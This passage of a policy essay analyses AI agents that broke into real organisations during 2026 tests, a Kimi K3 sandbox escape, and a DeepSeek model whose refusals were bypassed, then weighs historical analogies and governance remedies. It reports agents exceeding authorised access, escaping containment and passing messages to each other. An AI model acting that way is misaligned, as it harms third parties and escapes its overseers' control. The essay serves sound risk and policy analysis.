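The leading developers may have more accidents because their models are more capable. This fits the Hugging Face attack, in which agents combined several previously unknown software flaws. It fits the other break-ins less well, because Anthropic's models mostly used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Gemini guessed a password or found exposed login details. A less advanced agent could probably have done the same with a similar task and an open connection.

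The number of tests explains those cases better. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. A smaller developer with 5,000 similar runs and the same incident rate would have a 90 per cent chance of no incidents. Even at five times the rate, it would have a 59 per cent chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a company is careful if it runs few tests.

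The number of runs is also a crude measure of exposure. Unauthorised actions occurred in about one in five runs of the British test, so most of the runs in Anthropic's count were probably far less hazardous than those. A fair comparison would count only runs that combined a capable model, a hacking task and an open connection, without the filters that protect the public version.

Much of this exposure comes from safety work, since developers test a model's hacking abilities before releasing it. A company that skips these tests avoids this kind of accident, but its customers may have one later. Anthropic calculates that the filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the company's three main incidents, but downloaded models lack this protection.

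Giving different models the same task removes differences in exposure. Anthropic recreated parts of these incidents in simulation, and in one exercise Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 per cent of replays of the British case, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The number of tests cannot fully explain gaps this large. They also suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually dangerous, even though Anthropic had the best safety grade.

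Timing also mattered. Infobae reports that warning Mythos 5 about the harm before the attack began lowered the 83 per cent figure to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when researchers added explicit evidence that its targets were real.

### More disclosure

Most of these cases became public after one victim, Hugging Face, announced that it had been attacked. That led OpenAI to disclose its role, which led Anthropic to search its records. Irregular then told Google, which informed the affected companies and the authorities but kept its incidents from the public until The Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, several of the other cases might still be unknown.

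Finding such accidents also takes money and staff. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, so the company scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had its own model review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no other cases of similar severity. A small developer that keeps few records could not run such a search.

The famous cases are only part of the total. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* cites an incident-tracking website that attributes dozens of unintended cyberattacks this year to AI systems.

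The nearest Chinese equivalent involves Moonshot's Kimi K3, which escaped a test environment made by UK AISI but did not hack anyone, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration flaw and records no direct harm. The American start-up Frontier discovered the escape, so the case is not evidence of how Moonshot runs its own tests.

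Știrile ProTV also describes an attack with a DeepSeek model that exposed millions of patients' medical records at a European telecoms provider and 13 related companies. This was misuse, because an unknown person had bypassed the model's refusals and chosen its goals. Anna Pham, who discovered the attack, stressed that the agent did exactly what its operator wanted. Harm from followers' models may appear more often as misuse, because once the weights are public, most of the people running a model are outside the company that made it.

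### Good rules and poor practice

The safety index could not have detected these failures. Its researchers stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. By then, Anthropic's agents had broken into at least two organisations, Gemini had entered three, and OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for three weeks, but none of this was public. Readers also can't tell from a published framework whether anyone has checked an internet connection.

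That check would have taken very little time or money, so competitive pressure is a poor explanation for skipping it. Anthropic concedes that a test containing only fictional companies can look low-risk. Like the designers of the Chernobyl reactor, the people who set up the tests apparently saw little benefit in an extra precaution.

Practice at the leading firms clearly fell short of what their documents suggested, but it was not necessarily worse than practice elsewhere. DeepSeek and xAI may check their connections less carefully but have had more luck, run fewer tests or faced less scrutiny. Poor practice explains why the leading firms had accidents at all, while differences in exposure and reporting could together explain why the known cases cluster there.

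### What would separate the explanations

One outside team could search every developer's test records by the same method, including those of developers with no known accidents. If all developers had about the same number of accidents per comparable run, differences in exposure would explain the clustering. If the low-graded developers had more per run, Danzig would be right about followers, and uneven reporting would have hidden the pattern. If they had fewer, the leaders would have a problem with their standards in practice.

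Developers with something to hide would probably refuse, so evidence from victims would help too. Hugging Face detected its attackers without help from OpenAI. If many organisations traced unexplained automated attacks to their source, the results would depend much less on how open each developer is.

Investigators also need to know what happened inside a company before the accident. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and includes staff interviews, so it could yield more information about practice than the six days at OpenAI did.

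A fair count must include models the public never sees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a separate METR report, published in November, that found three unreleased models drove much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Two of the worst incidents of the year, at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's third case, involved such internal models.

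### Airliners shot down by air defences

Military accidents with computer-aided weapons are closer to Danzig's original concern, and uneven reporting matters less when the loss is an airliner.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, one of the world's most advanced air-defence systems. Its computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported a fighter descending towards them. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor missile launcher shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 on board. Iranian investigators found that the crew had not realigned the launcher after moving it, and fired without permission when they couldn't reach their commanders.

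Both crews were expecting an attack. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the Iranian crew made its mistake a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. The Iranian case fits Danzig's picture of a less careful actor better, since a misaligned launcher and a broken link to headquarters are failures of basic procedure. The American crew had far better equipment and still misread it. Iran falsely denied responsibility for three days, while the United States admitted the shooting the same day but at first wrongly claimed that the airliner had been descending outside its normal route.

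The Patriot batteries that killed three British and American airmen in 2003 combined high exposure with poor practice. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion of Iraq, so the batteries had far more friendly aircraft to misidentify than enemy missiles to stop. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed badly, and that the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises before the war. Nobody publishes how many civil or friendly aircraft each country's missile crews track while they expect an attack, so we can't tell from these cases whose accident rate is higher.

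## What reduces the risk from the least careful actors?

The expected harm from followers' accidents is their exposure multiplied by their accident rate and by the harm each accident does, or E_F·r_F·H. Outsiders can lower the accident rate by helping careless actors improve their safety or by making trade with them depend on their safety standards. They can limit exposure by slowing the technology's spread, and reduce the harm from each accident by preparing for it. These remedies can interfere with each other. For example, a country that can't import a technology may miss the safety advice that comes with it.

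### Paying for safety abroad

Smallpox fits the weakest-link rule better than most accidents do, because travellers could carry the virus out of any country that still had it. When the World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, the disease was still spreading in about thirty countries, most of them poor. The United States had had no cases since 1949, yet it was spending about $150 million a year on prevention. The whole campaign cost roughly $300 million, and foreign donors paid about a third of that.

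Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, estimates that the benefits to the world of eradicating smallpox were more than 400 times the costs. Some countries couldn't eliminate the disease without help, so eradication depended on others assisting them. By Barrett's figures, the United States could have paid for the entire campaign and recovered the money within about two years of stopping vaccination. Barrett finds that the campaign still had trouble raising money and very nearly failed, even though gains this large should have prevented free riding. A country that would gain by paying the whole bill gains even more if another country pays it, which may be why so many held back.

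The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. A year later Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox that came from a laboratory in her building.

Smallpox vaccine was unusually easy to give away. It had little military value, local staff could quickly learn to use it, and anyone could check the result by looking for new cases. Help with nuclear reactors was harder to provide. In 1992 the G7 agreed to support safety improvements at Soviet-designed reactors, and Western governments pressed for the closure of the most dangerous ones. Ukraine shut the last working reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000, after years of bargaining over who would pay for replacement power.

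The European Union had more leverage over countries that wanted to join it. Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia agreed to close eight reactors as a condition of membership, and had done so by the end of 2009. The EU set aside about €3.8 billion up to 2020 to help them deal with the consequences. Armenia had no prospect of membership. It closed its nuclear plant after the 1988 earthquake but restarted one reactor in 1995 because it was severely short of electricity. An EU offer of €100 million did not persuade it to close the plant again.

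Closing a reactor ends the risk of a meltdown there. The value of the improvements at reactors that stayed open is harder to measure, because meltdowns are so rare that not having one is weak evidence that the improvements worked. Critics also worried that the improvements would give governments a reason to keep running reactors they might otherwise have closed.

### Inspections by other operators

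Nuclear companies also began to check each other. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which they founded in 1989 in response to Chernobyl, sends engineers from other companies to watch how a plant's staff work. These engineers can notice bad habits that documents would not reveal, and their hosts have less reason to hide problems because the reports are confidential.

American operators had set up a similar body after Three Mile Island. Its ratings affect how much a plant pays for insurance. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of it *Hostages of Each Other*, because each company knew that an accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them. This gives each company an unusual reason to care about its competitors' safety.

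Accidents became less frequent after Chernobyl, but designs, training and regulation changed in the same years, so nobody can say how much the visits contributed. Visiting engineers may also overlook the same risks as their hosts. TEPCO belonged to the association long before the Fukushima accident, but the reviews at that time focused on how staff operated a plant and paid much less attention to whether its design could withstand a large tsunami. The association widened the reviews after the accident.

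China is the most encouraging example of a latecomer that had this kind of contact with foreign operators. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Schmidt Sciences, which supports his research, that China "has achieved a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, a finding he called puzzling. Foreign contact may partly explain that record. Outsiders can verify the aviation record much more easily than the nuclear one.

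### Sharing weapon safety with rivals

Ding also studied four cases in which the United States considered helping other states keep their nuclear weapons safe. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), he argues that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was. A government can share a simple safety device by describing the idea. A complex one also requires tacit knowledge, which engineers gain from practice and can hardly write down. To pass it on, engineers from both countries have to work closely together and trust each other not to use the contact for spying.

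Between 1961 and 1963 the United States shared the idea of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without its code from arming a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. It did so because American officials feared that an unauthorised Soviet launch could start a war. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech. The early versions were so simple that learning about the idea was most of the help another country needed to build them. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, but it is hard to tell how much the American information influenced that work.

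The directors of American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting each other in 1992, so their engineers already had working relationships when the two governments signed a formal agreement. Starting in 1994, the engineers worked together for more than ten years on complex problems such as keeping warheads safe during storage and transport.

China was interested in the American locks in the early 1990s, but by then the locks were much more closely tied to warhead design, and the Clinton administration feared that sharing them would reveal too much about American weapons. Scientists from the two countries' laboratories did begin meeting in the mid-1990s. Those contacts collapsed in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

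American officials considered sharing advanced locks with Pakistan after its nuclear tests in 1998, and more urgently after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They again decided that the locks would reveal too much. Pakistani and American engineers had little experience working together, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American device might contain a hidden off switch. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had instead supplied less sensitive help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

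Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but we can't fully separate trust between engineers from relations between governments using those cases. Russia in the 1990s was friendly, short of money and responsible for thousands of poorly guarded warheads, so the United States had unusually strong reasons to help. The locks also protect mainly against unauthorised use and do little to make a bomb safe in a burning aircraft, so the easiest case of sharing is weak evidence about preventing accidents.

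Scientists can keep some of these relationships going when governments can't. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. The programme built on older ties between the two countries' scientists. According to NTI (2026), strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, but experts from both countries met outside Beijing in July 2026.

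RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the case of the weapon locks to suggest that the United States might do better to discuss AI risk-management protocols and incident reporting with China than technical matters, since technical discussions could also advance Chinese capabilities. On Ding's theory, protocols and reporting practices should be relatively easy to share. But a developer that can't control its own agents may need technical help, which is harder to share.

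### When safety help increases the danger

Safety advice can also improve a technology's military uses, since advice that makes rockets more reliable can do the same for missiles. After a Chinese Long March rocket crashed into a town in 1996, engineers from American satellite companies advised the Chinese investigation. The companies later paid tens of millions of dollars to settle charges that they had shared technical information without a licence. Another Long March rocket failed in August 1996, but the series then had no more failures until 2009. People still dispute how much the Americans contributed to that record.

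Foreign help with safety may also encourage a riskier military posture. New nuclear states can avoid many accidents by storing their warheads unassembled, as Sagan observed, but better locks and safer designs make it more tempting to keep weapons ready to fire. Suppose a state keeps its weapons assembled for one month a year, and foreign help cuts the accident rate of assembled weapons by four-fifths. If the state then keeps them assembled all year, they are assembled for twelve times as long, and the expected number of accidents more than doubles.

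Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou considered a related problem in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1996). Helping new nuclear states with safety could reduce accidents, but other states might be less reluctant to build the weapons if they expected the same help. Both objections are weaker for secure storage, which is useful even if the weapons stay unassembled, than for devices that mainly make a ready weapon safer.

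### Making access depend on standards

Outsiders can do little to help a government that doesn't want to improve safety, but they may be able to withhold something it wants. Airline bans have led some national regulators to change, and port inspections seem to prevent some of the worst shipping accidents.

The United States requires buyers of its nuclear exports to accept legal duties on peaceful use, international safeguards and the physical protection of nuclear material, according to New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*. These conditions address weapons and theft. A supplier could also require a competent safety regulator, but a reluctant buyer might then choose another supplier. Carnegie Endowment (2017) noted serious doubt about whether China and Russia give enough priority to safety in the countries that buy their nuclear technology.

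Trager and his co-authors proposed an international certification system for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new organisation would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions, while each government remained responsible for supervising its own companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and would stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to them. Military AI would be exempt, because states are unlikely to open secret programmes to inspectors.

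The proposal borrows from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes a list of countries with weak rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely to tighten their laws, partly because banks became wary of doing business there. This is encouraging evidence that listing changes laws, but weaker evidence that it changes practice. Scores from ICAO, the aviation agency, show that enforcement can lag far behind the law.

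Such a scheme depends on how much of the market its members control. Suppose the founders make up 40 per cent of the world market for AI products. Country A finds it worthwhile to qualify once members make up at least 35 per cent, so it joins, which raises the members' share to 55 per cent. Country B, whose threshold is 50 per cent, then joins too. If the founders had started with 30 per cent, neither country would have joined.

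The members would also need to detect violations. A customs officer can recognise a banned aircraft but can't tell which AI model helped to design a machine part. Import bans would have even less effect on open-weight models, which people can download without buying anything. Chip controls are easier to enforce, but they become less effective as more countries learn to make their own advanced chips.

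The certifiers would also have to be willing to fail powerful members. The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, and American companies had most of the known AI accidents of 2026. If the organisation certified the United States anyway, other countries could reasonably see it as a way to protect American business. The United States is also unlikely to join soon. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Trump spoke against global AI regulation in Shenzhen in November.

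### Slowing the spread

Export controls can delay a follower by denying it equipment. In Gan's scenario, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, but only 4.4 months if it had the leader's computing power. These figures follow from assumed inputs and don't measure the effect of real controls. Because the scenario's follower advances mostly by copying at first, better protection of secrets would initially slow it more than a shortage of chips for its own research.

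Developers can cause a similar delay by keeping a model private. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and released it in stages over the next nine months. Two Brown University graduates had published their own version by August. Such a delay reduces accidents only if somebody uses the time to find faults, agree on standards or prepare defences.

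Controls can also make a follower less safe. India's isolation after its 1974 nuclear test may be one reason for its high recorded rate of reactor accidents. If a control halves a country's exposure but more than doubles its accident rate by cutting it off from experienced engineers, the expected number of accidents rises.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres. Four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China wanted to build its own chips, and guessed that China was many years behind. The low orders could mean that China is falling behind,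 but they could also mean that American controls are losing their leverage.

The resentment is easier to see, since China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rule and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet both leaders promised more cooperation on AI that same week, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, so the controls have not ended talks on safety. They may still limit what officials and engineers are willing to tell each other, because Ding's cases suggest that help with complex technology depends on trust.

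### Preparing for other people's accidents

Some accidents will happen whatever outsiders do, but an early warning can reduce the harm. On 28 April 1986, instruments at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Within five months, governments had agreed on a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, although reporting is voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons.

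After the SARS epidemic, governments revised the international health rules. A country must now tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO can't punish a government that delays, and a government that expects travel bans has a reason to delay.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers focus their planning on preventing disasters and plan too little for how they would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a public register of planned responses. An independent panel would describe possible emergencies, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources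 they had set aside. The authority running the register could find gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to shut down a server.

To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests that participants post bonds and lose them if they fail to act when they said they would. He admits that companies would resist, because precise commitments cost money and reduce their freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors. AI emergencies are also harder to classify than reactor accidents. But the register has an advantage over the certification scheme, because each participant can benefit from better plans even if the least careful developer never joins.

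Hotlines are meant to stop an accident from starting a war. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other of accidents that risked nuclear war. But governments don't always use these channels. When India accidentally fired a missile in 2022, it reportedly didn't use the hotline between the Indian and Pakistani armies to warn Pakistan. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

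Another problem with an AI hotline is that the responsible government may not know what has happened. OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack five days after the victim announced it. If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials would have had nothing useful to tell Beijing during those five days. Companies would therefore need to improve their internal monitoring before a hotline could be useful.

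### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the Trump administration. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation.

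Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December and set the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce by then how it will introduce controls, including some to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

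The controls address the kind of failure that caused the break-ins of 2026, and an auditor could check whether a test machine meant to be isolated is offline. But each company will hire its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts, and the accord has no legal penalties. Its members include xAI, the American company with the lowest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, but not Mistral or any of the three Chinese companies.

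### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House planned for the dialogue to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and Beijing also announced a round for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The White House set no date for opening the channel. It also had not defined which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology publication.

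In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the US and Chinese governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

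In a November speech, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. If they do, it would be the kind of help with general methods that RAND recommended.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement. It is unclear whether this meeting was the exchange due by November or whether officials held a separate one. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit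 in Miami in mid-December.

The agreement on military decisions would not have prevented the airliner disasters, because people were involved in both. It could still reduce the risk that a faulty system starts a war before anyone can stop it, provided the person in charge has time to check the computer's conclusion and the authority to reject it.

A verified pause in AI development would require much more than the present talks. Gan showed that restraint by the leader alone can increase the total risk, so he also modelled an agreement that binds both countries. The agreement would hold as long as monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the time a cheating follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years.

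In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months. If both countries also carry out verified safety research, it lasts about 25 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, it lasts about 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth starting. The exact figures depend on assumed payoffs, but they are a reason to develop cheap inspection methods before negotiating a pause.

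### The network of national AI institutes

Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. They have run joint tests to see whether institutes in different countries get the same results from the same model, because any certification scheme would need consistent results. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

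The network does not license developers or investigate accidents, and most members depend on companies for access to their models. The EU is an exception, because its AI Office has had legal powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. Members can also test open-weight models without relying on the developer for access, as the British and American institutes did in 2026 with Moonshot's Kimi K3. This allows them to examine models from countries outside the network.
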